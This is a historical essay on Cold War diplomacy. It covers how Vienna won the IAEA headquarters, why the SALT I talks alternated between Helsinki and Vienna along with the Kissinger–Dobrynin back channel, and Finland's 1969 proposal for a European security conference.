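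The State Department needed other governments, including the Soviet Union's, to accept the agency's statute. According to Lebzelter, its officials feared that insisting on a seat in the United States might wreck the project. By late May they had apparently narrowed the choice to Vienna and Geneva. They acknowledged that Geneva had better technical facilities, but thought that opposing Vienna would be extremely difficult and would probably fail.

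Gruber had asked to see the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who was about to leave Washington. A deputy under secretary was to receive him instead on 25 May, and the European bureau wrote its memorandum to prepare for that meeting. It listed the points that Gruber was likely to make:

- Austria was neutral only in military matters. It had held free elections, most recently on 13 May, and had joined the Council of Europe in April despite charges that this was not neutral behaviour.
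- The United States had invested more than a billion dollars in Austria since the war. It had an interest in treating the country as part of the Western world, and the agency's presence might even help to preserve Austrian independence.
- Most of the countries concerned already wanted Vienna. By agreeing, the Americans would speed up the negotiations, gain goodwill and save their firmness towards the Soviets and Indians for harder questions.
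- Austrians would not understand American opposition, and the Soviets would exploit it as a sign that the West had abandoned them.
- Austria belonged to the United Nations and Switzerland did not.
- The Austrian government would spare no effort to provide the facilities. Vienna was also cheap, easy to reach and known for its science.

These were the bureau's predictions of what Gruber would say. They still show which arguments American officials found persuasive, because the bureau advised the deputy under secretary to tell Gruber that many of his points were valid and to promise to discuss the matter with Dulles. In making its recommendation, the bureau relied on an attached telegram from Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Vienna, who was replying to reservations about the city raised in an earlier discussion with Dulles.

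In June 1956 the United States declared its support for Vienna. Lebzelter, following the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, explains that the Americans did not want to argue against the city once the Soviet Union had signalled its consent. The memorandum fits this explanation, since the bureau was mainly weighing the political damage of a refusal. Lebzelter also repeats the historian Oliver Rathkolb's claim that Austria gained a decisive advantage over Geneva by being ready to recognise the United States as the only nuclear power. This is hard to believe as it stands, because the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and Austria could hardly have denied this while asking for Soviet support.

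### How the choice became official

Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro also offered to host the agency, but Geneva was Vienna's main rival. The Swiss worked hard to win the seat, and the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, preferred Geneva because he wanted to keep UN organisations in as few cities as possible. On 22 October 1956, as governments were completing the statute in New York, an atomic energy committee of 82 states voted unanimously to propose Vienna.

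Two weeks later Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary. Austrian politicians worried that their government's reaction would turn Moscow against Vienna, and Matsch kept asking the Americans whether they still supported the city. The worry had some basis. Lebzelter writes that in early 1957 the Americans and the Soviets both considered moving the agency's first General Conference to Geneva.

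The conference opened in Vienna's Konzerthaus, a concert hall, on 1 October 1957. The agency's secretariat had already moved there from New York, so few people expected the delegates to choose another city, and they confirmed Vienna as the seat. On 23 October, in the IAEA's *Permanent Headquarters of the Agency* (1957), they also approved the text of an agreement with Austria and authorised the director general to conclude it. The American embassy in Vienna had earlier suggested Gruber for director general, on the grounds that the post should go to someone from a neutral state, but it went to an American, W. Sterling Cole.

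The countries that agreed on Vienna still disagreed about safeguards, the inspections and other checks meant to keep countries from using the agency's help to make weapons. India and the Soviet Union, two of Vienna's main supporters, opposed the American position. According to the National Security Archive, the Americans took a "no retreat" approach, and the Soviets joined the agency despite "complete skepticism" that it would be effective.

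Choosing neutral Austria as the seat could not have done much about this dispute, because the sides were not simply East and West. Röhrlich's *The Cold War, the developing world* describes American–Soviet understanding during the negotiations as at times strikingly good. Uranium-producing states and those that expected to receive the agency's help often opposed each other as rival blocs, and many developing countries warned against "atomic colonialism".

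### How much did neutrality explain?

Neutrality helps explain why the agency was not based in the United States or another NATO country. The Soviet Union objected to an American seat and would probably have objected to Copenhagen, since Denmark belonged to NATO. Lebzelter reports that the Soviet Union accepted Austria because it was neutral.

Neutrality cannot explain why Vienna beat Geneva, because Switzerland was also neutral, had been for much longer, and Moscow seemed ready to accept Geneva. Geneva also had better facilities and the secretary-general's support. Lobbying probably mattered most at this stage. By May the Austrians had gathered so many promises of support that the Americans would have had to campaign against a likely majority for a city they only moderately preferred.

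American officials gave way on Vienna partly because they wanted to tie Austria to the West. In Washington the Austrian case rested on the country's Western sympathies, while the Soviets could back the same city as neutral ground. Both positions were possible because Austria's neutrality was military and left it free to join the Council of Europe. Austria also had the advantage over Switzerland of belonging to the United Nations, though this probably mattered little, since the UN already had its European office in Geneva. Vienna's low living costs also helped, but they appear only at the end of the American memorandum, as a supporting technical argument.

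Austria wanted to host the agency mostly for prestige. Later governments justified hosting as a form of national security, but Lebzelter does not find this argument in the debate of 1956–57. It appears by July 1959, when the American, Soviet and British negotiators in Geneva discussed putting a centre for the control of nuclear weapons in Vienna. Bruno Kreisky, the new foreign minister, said Austria would gladly accept because the centre would make the country much safer. The centre did not come about at the time.

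### The headquarters agreement

Cole and Figl signed the *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* on 11 December 1957. It has 52 sections, and Lebzelter describes it as the model for Austria's later headquarters agreements. Most of it limits what the Austrian state may do on its own territory.

The premises are inviolable under section 9. Without the director general's consent, no Austrian official may enter them on duty, and nobody may serve legal papers or seize property there. Austrian law still applies inside, but the agency may make its own regulations, which override Austrian law where the two conflict. In return, the agency must not shelter people who are avoiding arrest or extradition. Austria has to police the boundaries, and if power or water runs short, it must treat the agency's needs as equal to those of essential government departments.

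The entry rules in section 27 mattered most to governments on bad terms with Austria or its friends. Austria must help delegates, their families and their staff to enter, stay and leave, and must issue any visas promptly and free of charge. The same rules cover agency officials, observers from non-member states and accredited journalists. Austria may not refuse or expel any of them for what they do in their official capacity. It may expel someone who abuses the right of residence, but only with the foreign minister's approval and, for a delegate, after consulting the delegate's government. Under section 48, the agreement applies whether or not Austria has diplomatic relations with the state concerned, so Austria would have to admit delegates even from a government it did not recognise.

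Section 15 bars Austria from censoring or intercepting the agency's official messages and lets the agency use codes, couriers and sealed bags, as an embassy does. The delegations have similar rights, which protect their governments' instructions from Austrian interference.

The agency is immune from lawsuits unless it waives this protection, and Austria may not search or confiscate its property. Individuals' immunities depend on their role. Each country's governor on the agency's board and each resident representative has the status of an ambassador. Visiting delegates are immune from arrest, and from legal action over anything they say or do in their official functions. Ordinary staff can be arrested, but are also immune from legal action over their official words and acts. Because immunity is meant to protect the work, a member state is supposed to waive a delegate's immunity where it would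 obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the work.

Austria kept little power to change these terms alone. Under section 47, it must work out with the agency any security precautions that affect the agreement. Disputes that negotiation cannot settle go to three arbitrators, one chosen by each side and the third by the first two. If Austria gives another international organisation better terms, it must offer them to the agency as well. The agreement ends only if both sides consent or the agency moves its headquarters out of the country, and the agency decides whether to move. In exchange, Austria is not internationally responsible for what the agency does, except as a member.

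The IAEA was in a much stronger position in Vienna than the delegations that had to accept Swiss security conditions in Geneva in 1985. Austria had given up most such controls over the agency in advance, and a later government could not take them back just because it disliked a delegation or a decision.

### What Austria paid

Austria's early costs were small. Lebzelter cites a September 1957 newspaper report that put the country's preparations at about 10 million schillings and expected the agency's staff to spend 50,000 to 100,000 schillings a day in the city. At that rate, their spending would have matched the outlay in 100 to 200 days, although the money went to shops and landlords rather than the treasury. After the conference the government considered housing the agency in the Hofburg, but the staff would have needed rooms belonging to the national library and the ethnographic museum.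 The agency moved instead into the Grand Hotel on the Ringstrasse, the boulevard around the old city.

The expense grew when Austria won a second organisation, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). In the secret ballot for its headquarters in December 1966, Vienna came third in the first round, behind Paris and Nairobi, but beat Paris by 72 votes to 47 in the fourth. Lebzelter finds that Austrian diplomats now stressed economic arguments more than neutrality. They also could not count on the other neutrals for support. The Swiss government instructed its representative to prefer New York, then Nairobi, and to back Vienna only if it looked likely to win.

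In February 1967 Austria offered to build a joint headquarters for both organisations at its own expense. Austria would own the building and lease it to them for 99 years at a symbolic rent of one schilling. The federal government was to pay 65 per cent of the cost and the city of Vienna 35 per cent, and the city also provided the land. The building, the Vienna International Centre, opened on 23 August 1979. Lebzelter gives the following figures for the project. The last three are ceilings on financing set by law, so they are not directly comparable with the first estimate.

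| Year | Million schillings | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 540 | Rough estimate for a building to house the IAEA and UNIDO |
| 1972 | 6,500 | First financing ceiling |
| 1975 | 12,800 | Second ceiling, without the planned conference centre |
| 1979 | 16,500 | Third ceiling, with the conference centre |

Part of the increase came from careless promises. In April 1967, after Vienna had won the vote, the foreign minister Lujo Toncic-Sorinj told UNIDO's board that Austria would also take account of the organisation's special wishes. Austria's Court of Audit later found that he had not needed to make this unlimited commitment. A UN paper of 1966 had implied space for about 1,050 UNIDO staff, but by 1971 Austria was guaranteeing room for more than 4,500 people from the two organisations together. They then grew less than forecast, leaving about 2,000 offices without prospective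 occupants. Austrian diplomats had to persuade the United Nations to move other units to Vienna, including its commission on trade law, which was somewhat reluctant to leave New York.

The two main parties fought over the project for most of the 1970s. The conservative People's Party had made the offer of 1967, but Kreisky's Socialists governed from 1970 and built the centre. Kreisky's government chose a design by the Austrian Johann Staber, which an international jury had ranked fourth, over the jury's first choice, by the American architect Cesar Pelli. The conservatives alleged favouritism, and parliament set up two inquiries into the project. The Court of Audit criticised the way the government had singled out Staber's design but found no evidence that local patriotism had motivated the choice. Parliament had passed the first financing law unanimously in 1972, but only the Socialists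 voted for the second in 1975. In the 1979 election the conservatives used posters to accuse the government of wasting five million schillings a day on a single office building.

The conservatives objected to the price and size of the centre, but they repeatedly said that they wanted the organisations in Vienna. The government could also point to benefits at home, since one estimate quoted by Lebzelter found that 92 to 95 per cent of the construction money stayed in Austria. On the day the centre opened, the *Financial Times* quoted Kreisky's defence of the expense: "A large army would cost us more and bring us less." Nobody can test that claim, because no one attacked Austria, which was also protected by the State Treaty and the balance between the alliances. But the claim shows how far the purpose of hosting had shifted since Figl's argument about prestige.

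The Austrian public was less warm toward the agency than the diplomats were in their speeches. In 1970 the Austrian broadcaster ORF showed a satirical programme that portrayed the IAEA as a place of needless conferences and cocktail parties. According to the University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA*, the director general, Sigvard Eklund, complained to the foreign minister that the Austrian authorities had allowed it, and tried without success to prevent a repeat. In 1978, while the centre was still under construction, Austria banned nuclear power by law, but the agency stayed in Vienna even though it promoted nuclear power.

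## Why did the strategic arms talks alternate between Helsinki and Vienna?

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a single city, so their delegations alternated between Helsinki and Vienna for two and a half years.

On 1 July 1968 President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would discuss limits on long-range nuclear weapons and on defences against them. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments had not yet announced a date or place when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, and the invasion postponed the talks indefinitely. Richard Nixon revived the plan after he became president in January 1969, and his government began looking for a site that June.

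### How the Americans ended up in Helsinki

On 11 June Nixon's secretary of state, William Rogers, told Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that the Americans could begin the talks at the end of July. They had discussed Geneva before, but Rogers now thought it less suitable because of the other activities there, and he mentioned Vienna or Helsinki instead. He also suggested that one delegation might first spend a couple of weeks in the other side's capital. The only known account of the conversation is Rogers's report to Nixon that evening, which the State Department has published.

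Nine days later Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the delegation, sent Rogers a paper comparing the possible sites. Smith wanted to reduce what he called the "circus" aspects of the talks. He ranked Washington and Moscow first, then Vienna, then Geneva, and last Helsinki, which Rogers had already offered to the Soviets.

On 12 September, Rogers told the Finnish foreign minister, Ahti Karjalainen, that the Americans might propose Helsinki as one possible site. Karjalainen answered that Finland would be pleased, provided both powers wanted it. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* (1969), Rogers also called Finland "a neutral in the best sense" and said he found Swedish neutrality harder to understand.

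On 20 October Dobrynin gave Nixon the Soviet answer, a draft announcement that the talks would open in Helsinki on 17 November. Nixon, who preferred Vienna, asked why the draft named Helsinki. Dobrynin replied that the choice made little difference to Moscow, but Secretary of State Rogers had proposed Helsinki in June and the Soviets had agreed. Nixon said Rogers had been instructed to point out the city's difficulties. Dobrynin answered that all Rogers had said to Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, was "to hell with 'Sinki", and that this was not a diplomatic suggestion. As a compromise, he proposed starting in Helsinki and then moving to Vienna.

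Nixon's complaint about Rogers is hard to reconcile with the record. Rogers mentioned no difficulties with Helsinki in his report of 11 June, and in September he was still presenting the city as an American idea. The White House had also kept the State Department out of the October meeting. Dobrynin had arranged that meeting by telephoning Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. When Kissinger asked whether he had gone through the State Department, Dobrynin said he had spoken only to Kissinger. According to the State Department's note on the call, Kissinger said he would keep it that way.

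Smith objected to Helsinki for months and regretted "losing this first trick in the SALT game". In his memoirs he wrote that the Soviets "naturally pounced" on a city so close to Leningrad. He told Rogers and the White House that Helsinki was unfit for negotiating in winter, and he got security officials to warn that many Soviet agents worked in Finland. Rogers thought that the Americans had offered a choice of cities and that the Soviets' acceptance of one amounted to a contract.

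Closeness to Leningrad was probably only part of Helsinki's appeal to Moscow. Janos Gereben, an American newspaperman who covered the opening, thought the Soviets wanted Helsinki mainly to avoid Vienna. In *Salt and Pepper*, Gereben (1969) explained that Austria had protested loudly against the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia and sheltered refugees, while Finland had kept silent. He offered no source, but Kissinger seems to have believed something similar, telling Dobrynin that December that Nixon preferred Vienna, "with which we know you have problems". The Soviets did not have to argue for Helsinki, because the Americans had named it first.

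### From Helsinki to Vienna and back

Smith got the White House to agree that the United States would not accept Helsinki for later phases. But as the first session was ending, he reported that the Soviet delegation insisted on staying there. Nixon wanted Kissinger to remind Dobrynin of their October conversation. "Tell him we gave in on Helsinki and why not Vienna," Nixon said, adding that the next site should be Geneva or Vienna.

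Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on the evening of 19 December. According to the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he said Nixon had accepted Helsinki only because he understood the talks could start there and move elsewhere. Dobrynin asked whether the Americans wanted Geneva. Kissinger said the president preferred Vienna and that a compromise would look very constructive. Dobrynin promised to ask Moscow but warned that the next day was Saturday.

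The Soviets gave way, and the second session opened in Vienna in April 1970. But the third session returned to Helsinki in November, despite Smith's objection to meeting there in winter. "Later we had to compromise," he wrote. Each side had refused to settle permanently in the city the other preferred, and alternating between the two meant that neither had to give in.

The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the American records of SALT I names seven sessions, four in Helsinki and three in Vienna.

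| Session | City | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helsinki | November–December 1969 | The delegations explored each other's views and agreed to keep the talks private |
| 2 | Vienna | April–August 1970 | Both sides made proposals but disagreed over which weapons to count |
| 3 | Helsinki | November–December 1970 | The Soviets pressed for a treaty on missile defences alone |
| 4 | Vienna | March–May 1971 | The two governments announced an understanding reached outside the talks |
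| 5 | Helsinki | July–September 1971 | The delegations completed side agreements on nuclear accidents and the Washington–Moscow hot line |
| 6 | Vienna | November 1971–February 1972 | The delegations narrowed their differences over the missile-defence treaty |
| 7 | Helsinki | March–May 1972 | The delegations finished the texts that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow |

Each change of city was a burden because it meant moving two delegations with their interpreters, files and coding equipment. When the second series of talks, SALT II, began in November 1972, the two governments agreed to stay in Geneva, which FAS attributes to the administrative cost of changing sites. Rowny, the American military representative in SALT II, told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that the rotation had become a "logistic headache". He also remembered Geneva as one of the SALT I cities, but the index lists no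 session there.

Geneva was a natural choice once the two sides wanted a single city. Nixon had said in December 1969 that he would accept it, and Dobrynin had brought it up himself. Both already had large missions there. Helsinki was also about to fill with other diplomats, because the preparatory talks for the European security conference opened there in the same month as SALT II. The American and Soviet delegations bargained in Geneva for most of the next seven years, although Carter and Brezhnev signed the resulting treaty in Vienna.

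### What the hosts provided

The Finns opened the talks with a ceremony in the state banquet hall, which TheCollector's *How the Cold War Superpowers Tried to Reduce the Threat of* identifies as the Smolna building. After that the negotiators mostly used their own premises, holding the first working session in the American embassy and the second in the Soviet embassy. According to TIME's *SMILES AND SUSPICION AT SALT* (1969), the Americans had removed a glass partition between two offices to fit in a conference table, and the room was still barely large enough. The two sides tossed an American quarter to decide who would speak first, and the Soviets won by calling tails.

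Finland's largest visible contribution was a press centre in the Hotel Marski, with 40 teletype machines, 40 telephones and a staff of multilingual students. Gereben counted 300 journalists there. They received little news because the Americans had accepted a Soviet proposal to ban announcements and background briefings. The full text of one notice was that the negotiators had met that day for an hour and 35 minutes. The Finnish airline offered the journalists half-price domestic flights, and there was an icebreaker cruise. These arrangements kept them comfortable and away from the delegations.

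The Finnish government also stayed out of the negotiations. According to Gereben, the hosts told the diplomats at the opening ceremony that they would now leave them to their work. Finland provided good offices in the strict sense, since it hosted the talks but proposed nothing about missiles.

Helsinki could not provide privacy from Soviet intelligence. The American delegation worked from temporary offices in the consulate, and its security men suspected that Soviet agents had installed listening devices in three apartment buildings within a hundred yards of the consulate. On 19 November, two days after the talks opened, CIA director Richard Helms sent Kissinger a report on an incident whose details are still blacked out in the released copy. Smith had called the whole delegation together, warned everyone again about security in Helsinki and ordered them to report all local contacts with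 Soviets.

Helms suggested that the Soviets might be trying to provoke an official American protest, which they could describe as sabotage of the talks. Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt thought the CIA's interpretation far-fetched. Kissinger (1969), in *CIA REPORT ON SOVIET INTELLIGENCE ACTIVITIES AT TALKS IN HELSINKI*, told Nixon that Soviet activity of this kind was not surprising and that Smith's precautions were enough. Smith had been right about the agents, but the White House did not think they were a reason to leave Helsinki, and Soviet intelligence would hardly have ignored the delegation in Vienna.

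The Austrian government lent the Belvedere palace in Vienna for the opening of the second session in April 1970, but it seems to have had no more influence on the negotiations than Finland did. The index to the American records has entries for Cambodia, Cuba and Iran, but none for Austria or Finland. This is only a rough measure, because the editors were tracing American policy rather than the work of the hosts. But the index would probably include either government if it had passed messages or suggested terms that mattered to Washington.

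### What SALT I limited

The first series of talks produced two agreements, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles to two areas per country, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each. Limiting defences could reduce danger because a country had a reason to build more missiles if its rival could shoot many of them down. The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

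The Interim Agreement covered offensive missiles for five years. It did not reduce them. It froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, including those already under construction, and allowed limited growth at sea. FAS gives these figures:

| | Land-based launchers at signing | Submarine launchers, starting level | Submarine launchers, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 656 | 710 |
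| Soviet Union | about 1,618 | 740 | 950 |

To add sea-based launchers beyond its starting number, a country had to dismantle an equal number of older launchers. Neither side could convert launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones.

The Soviet totals were higher, but the agreement counted launchers, not warheads. The United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, and had more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. The agreement also left out missiles on mobile land launchers because the two sides could not agree on whether to ban them. Each side verified compliance with its own satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's.

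The delegations at first disagreed over which weapons to count. The Soviets wanted to define as "strategic" any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That would have included American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers, but not the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Americans wanted to discuss only intercontinental weapons. The Soviets then proposed to deal with missile defences alone and leave offensive weapons for later, which the Americans rejected. This second dispute led to a long deadlock that the negotiators in Helsinki and Vienna did not resolve.

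### Kissinger and Dobrynin

On 22 December 1969, the day the first session ended in Helsinki, Kissinger and Dobrynin had dinner in Washington. Dobrynin suggested that they meet regularly, take one subject at a time and explore possible solutions before anyone sent instructions. Kissinger asked Nixon for permission to meet Dobrynin every three weeks, and the president approved, according to the Office of the Historian's *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East*. Their meetings became a secret back channel between the two leaderships, bypassing the official delegations.

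Nixon and Kissinger wanted to control the talks because they saw arms control as a "tactical ingredient" in a wider strategy, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Under that strategy, agreements would give Soviet leaders a stake in peaceful relations. Tal writes in *SALT begins* that Nixon also hoped to use the talks to advance his policy on other subjects, but lost that hope in the spring of 1970. The arms specialists in Vienna could not bargain over those subjects, and they had little freedom even on arms because Smith had to clear his statements with Washington.

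During the second session, while Smith's delegation negotiated in Vienna, Kissinger discussed SALT with Dobrynin on the presidential yacht and in the White House. In early July Kissinger's staff drafted a message to Smith. The Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* includes an aide's comment that the draft gave Smith "very few details", though the aide understood that Kissinger did not think more were necessary. Kissinger then made many changes to the draft, so Smith may have learned somewhat more than the aide expected.

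The back channel mattered most in the first months of 1971. The Office of the Historian's *SALT I, 1969–1972* titles its chapter on August 1970 to May 1971 "From Stalemate to Breakthrough", and its index lists six documents in that chapter on Kissinger's talks with Dobrynin about missile defences. As a result of the talks, the two governments announced on 20 May 1971 that they would concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defences, work out "certain" limits on offensive weapons at the same time, and continue negotiating towards a fuller agreement on those weapons. This gave the Soviets a separate treaty on defences, but with a promise to the Americans that some limits on offensive weapons would accompany it.

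The fourth session was under way in Vienna, but Smith's delegation had no part in this bargain. The Office of the Historian describes the messages between Smith and Kissinger as often "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding". Kissinger risked settling a principle without consulting the people who knew which details it would affect, and leaving Smith to spend weeks defending a position that the White House was already giving up.

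### Helsinki and Moscow in May 1972

In April 1972 Kissinger went secretly to Moscow and discussed the missile limits with Brezhnev. Nixon followed in May for the summit, while the delegations were still drafting in Helsinki. The State Department's record of one of Nixon's meetings with Brezhnev shows how the Moscow and Helsinki negotiations were related.

Half an hour earlier, Brezhnev had read a cable from Helsinki containing a formula for how far each side could modernise its land-based missiles. He was inclined to accept it. He said the experts there were "very literate and competent people" who knew the finer points better than he did. Nixon wanted stronger wording, because senators would object if modernisation let the Soviets put much larger missiles into existing silos. The two agreed that the size of missiles and silos should not increase "significantly". They discussed whether this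 should mean 10 or 15 per cent, and Nixon left the details "to be worked out by professors".

Brezhnev next questioned the word "replacement" in the Helsinki text, fearing it would allow the military to swap one missile for a more powerful one. He let the matter drop after Kissinger said that the word dated from January 1971 and that the two sides had long since agreed on it. The delegations were between sessions that January, so the wording may well have come from the back channel.

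Brezhnev had seen a newspaper report that the United States planned ten new submarines with 24 missiles each, which he said would give the Americans a clear advantage. Nixon assured him that none would enter service during the five years of the agreement. At the end, Brezhnev suggested either sending instructions to the delegations in Helsinki or bringing them to Moscow. Nixon preferred Helsinki, so that the leaders could get on with other business.

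### What the neutral cities added

Nixon and Dobrynin discussed the site of the talks in the Oval Office, Kissinger and Dobrynin ended the deadlock in Washington, and the leaders settled or narrowed several of the last disputes in Moscow. These exchanges can make the official talks look like a front, with large delegations in Helsinki and Vienna waiting for news from elsewhere.

The understanding of May 1971 left the delegations much to do. It was only a few sentences long and did not specify which offensive weapons the limits would cover. The delegations needed another year and three sessions to turn it into agreements. The two arsenals differed so much that equal treatment required complicated rules, for example on which launchers a country could exchange for others and what counted as a converted silo. The heads of the delegations also initialled a set of agreed statements that interpreted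 the main texts. Kissinger and Dobrynin, who met for dinner every three weeks, could not have done all this in those meetings. Even in Moscow, Brezhnev and Nixon argued over sentences that others had drafted, and they sent the results back to Helsinki.

Such work benefits from quiet, because negotiators can try out an idea more easily if they do not have to defend it in the next morning's newspapers. The neutral cities helped provide that quiet, but the secrecy itself came from an agreement between the two delegations, which they could have made elsewhere. Gereben argued that Helsinki's dullness was an advantage, since negotiators there would have little to do in winter but work, unlike the delegates who danced their way through the Congress of Vienna in 1815.

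It is less certain that the talks needed neutral ground at all. Meeting in Helsinki and Vienna spared each delegation the drawbacks of working in its rival's capital. But in June 1969, when Smith wanted the quietest possible setting, he ranked Washington and Moscow above every neutral city on his list.

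## Was the European security conference Finland's own initiative?

The United States and the Soviet Union chose Helsinki for the first SALT session, and the Finnish government only had to agree. For the European security conference, which became the CSCE, Finland itself proposed Helsinki in a memorandum sent to governments in both alliances on 5 May 1969. It presented the proposal as its own idea, but several Western governments suspected that Moscow was behind it.

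### What Moscow asked for

The idea of a conference was certainly Soviet. *Freedom and Security* (Hechenblaikner and Brait, 2026) traces it to Soviet proposals of 1954 and 1966. Soviet leaders wanted other governments to accept Europe's postwar borders, including the one dividing Germany. At Bucharest in July 1966, the Warsaw Pact states called for the conference together with the withdrawal of foreign troops and the dissolution of both alliances, and Western governments responded cautiously.

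The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 interrupted this campaign. The Warsaw Pact revived it on 17 March 1969 with an appeal from Budapest. Diplomatic papers from fifteen countries, edited by Bürgisser and Zala (2026) in *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, show how the appeal reached Finland and what the Finns thought of it.

The Budapest Appeal was unusually mild. It contained no attacks on the United States or West Germany, and its main practical proposal was an early meeting of officials to settle the agenda. But it still called for recognition of existing borders and of East Germany's existence. The Hungarian ambassador delivered it to the Finnish foreign ministry on 29 March and mentioned Helsinki as a possible venue. On 8 April the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Kovalev, visited President Urho Kekkonen and said that Moscow wanted to start practical work immediately and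 hoped the Finnish government would be "favourably disposed to arranging" the conference.

Poland's foreign minister, Stefan Jędrychowski, had already outlined a similar role for Finland in a secret memorandum to his leadership on 4 April. He suggested that the Finns could sound out other governments, host the preparatory meeting and act as a kind of secretariat. One of his reasons was that the communist states could use their good relations with Finland to influence the preparations.

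### The memorandum of 5 May 1969

The Finnish foreign ministry first planned a modest reply. On 25 April one of its officials, Yrjö Väänänen, proposed a memorandum addressed only to the Soviet government. Finland would support a preparatory meeting if neutral states and members of both alliances took part, and would ask other governments for their views. Väänänen understood that Moscow stood to gain, because Western governments would find it harder to refuse a preparatory meeting than a full conference, and because merely discussing one would bring the Soviet Union back into European politics after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. East Germany would also have to be heard.

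A week later the government's foreign affairs committee approved a more ambitious proposal, a memorandum to all European governments, including both German states, and to the United States and Canada. In it Finland offered to host both the preparatory meeting and the conference if the governments concerned thought this appropriate.

| | Soviet and Warsaw Pact position, March–April 1969 | Finnish memorandum, 5 May 1969 |
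|---|---|---|
| Participants | European states, with American participation possible | All governments concerned, with the United States and Canada consulted from the start |
| First step | A preparatory meeting as early as possible | Consultations between governments, then a preparatory meeting once the conditions existed |
| Agenda | Recognition of borders and of East Germany's existence, and economic cooperation | Each participant could make its own proposals on European questions |

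The Finnish and Soviet positions differed in degree. Kovalev had told Kekkonen that the Warsaw Pact did not exclude American participation, and he too had spoken of thorough preparation. But the Soviet formula, as Jędrychowski quoted it, left the European states to decide "in which areas and to what extent" the United States could join the discussion. The Finns treated the United States and Canada as having a primary interest in European security. They also told their embassies that even the preparatory meeting should wait until there was broad agreement on holding a conference. Any important Western government could therefore delay the process by withholding its agreement.

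Neither condition was new. After the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, visited Finland in June 1966, the two governments jointly endorsed a "carefully prepared" conference of all concerned states. In late April 1969 the Nordic foreign ministers agreed on similar wording in Copenhagen. The Finns quoted that wording in their memorandum, so they answered a Soviet request partly in terms that three NATO members, Denmark, Norway and Iceland, had already accepted.

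### Did Finland act for Moscow?

On 12 September 1969, Rogers and the Finnish foreign minister, Karjalainen, discussed Helsinki as a site for both SALT and the European conference. According to the telegram published by the Office of the Historian, Karjalainen said that Finland's May proposal for the conference had been "entirely its own initiative" and that the Finns had wanted to get some movement. Rogers answered that the United States favoured a conference in principle but suspected that Moscow mainly wanted to distract attention from Czechoslovakia. He would accept Helsinki as the site if a conference took place.

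Karjalainen had given a different account in April. In her chapter of Hechenblaikner and Brait's volume, the historian Anna Graf-Steiner cites a report of 21 April 1969 from the Austrian embassy in Helsinki. According to the report, Karjalainen told the ambassador that his Soviet colleague had asked Finland to "make a start" by speaking out for an early conference. Finland did so two weeks later.

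This is the best evidence for the view that Finland acted for Moscow, and the Soviet reaction gives that view some support. When Kovalev received the memorandum, he thanked the Finnish government for its reasonable attitude to the Budapest Appeal, as if the memorandum were a reply to it. In Moscow, a deputy foreign minister called the memorandum a step in the right direction.

NATO governments had similar suspicions. According to a Turkish foreign ministry paper of July 1969 in Bürgisser and Zala's collection, the allies outside Scandinavia thought Finland was unlikely to have acted alone, but they agreed not to answer negatively. Britain replied that it had noted the offer and would "bear it in mind", a minister told Parliament on 25 July 1969 (Hansard). British officials had little enthusiasm for a conference. They expected the Soviet Union to use it to tighten its hold on Eastern Europe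 and weaken NATO, according to *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020), an article on the British government's history blog.

Karjalainen was not simply lying to Rogers. He was repeating the official line, since his ministry had instructed its embassies in May to describe the memorandum as a statement issued on Finland's "own initiative". The Finns had also disclosed the Soviet approach, with its date, at the start of the memorandum. His claim also referred to a particular plan, in which bilateral talks would lead to a preliminary conference and then to a full one in Helsinki. The Finns devised that sequence, although others had proposed the conference and suggested Helsinki as its site.

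Graf-Steiner concludes, citing the historians Thomas Fischer and Kimmo Rentola, that Finland reinterpreted the Soviet idea to pursue a neutrality more independent of Moscow. She disagrees with Fischer about Soviet tactics. In her account, he held that Moscow directed its interest mainly at Finland from 1968, whereas the Soviet and Austrian records show it courting Austria in the same weeks. If she is right, Moscow approached at least two neutral governments rather than specially choosing Finland as its agent, and Finland was the one that decided to act.

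The German question also gave Finland its own reason to act. Finland recognised neither German state and dealt with each through a commercial mission. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted recognition for East Germany. Recognising only East Germany would have damaged Finland's relations with West Germany and its claim to be neutral, while a flat refusal would have irritated Moscow. As a prospective host, Finland could present its equal treatment of the two German states as a service to European security. This argument appeared in the embassies' instructions, which described the even-handed German policy as the source of Finland's "special status". A conference at which both states sat as equals would also spread the problem among all the participants.

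This motive does not appear in the Finnish papers of April and May 1969, so it remains an inference. Later events are consistent with it. In its next proposal, in November 1970, Finland stressed that taking part did not imply legal recognition of existing political circumstances in Europe. It established diplomatic relations with both German states in January 1973, after they had signed a treaty with each other.

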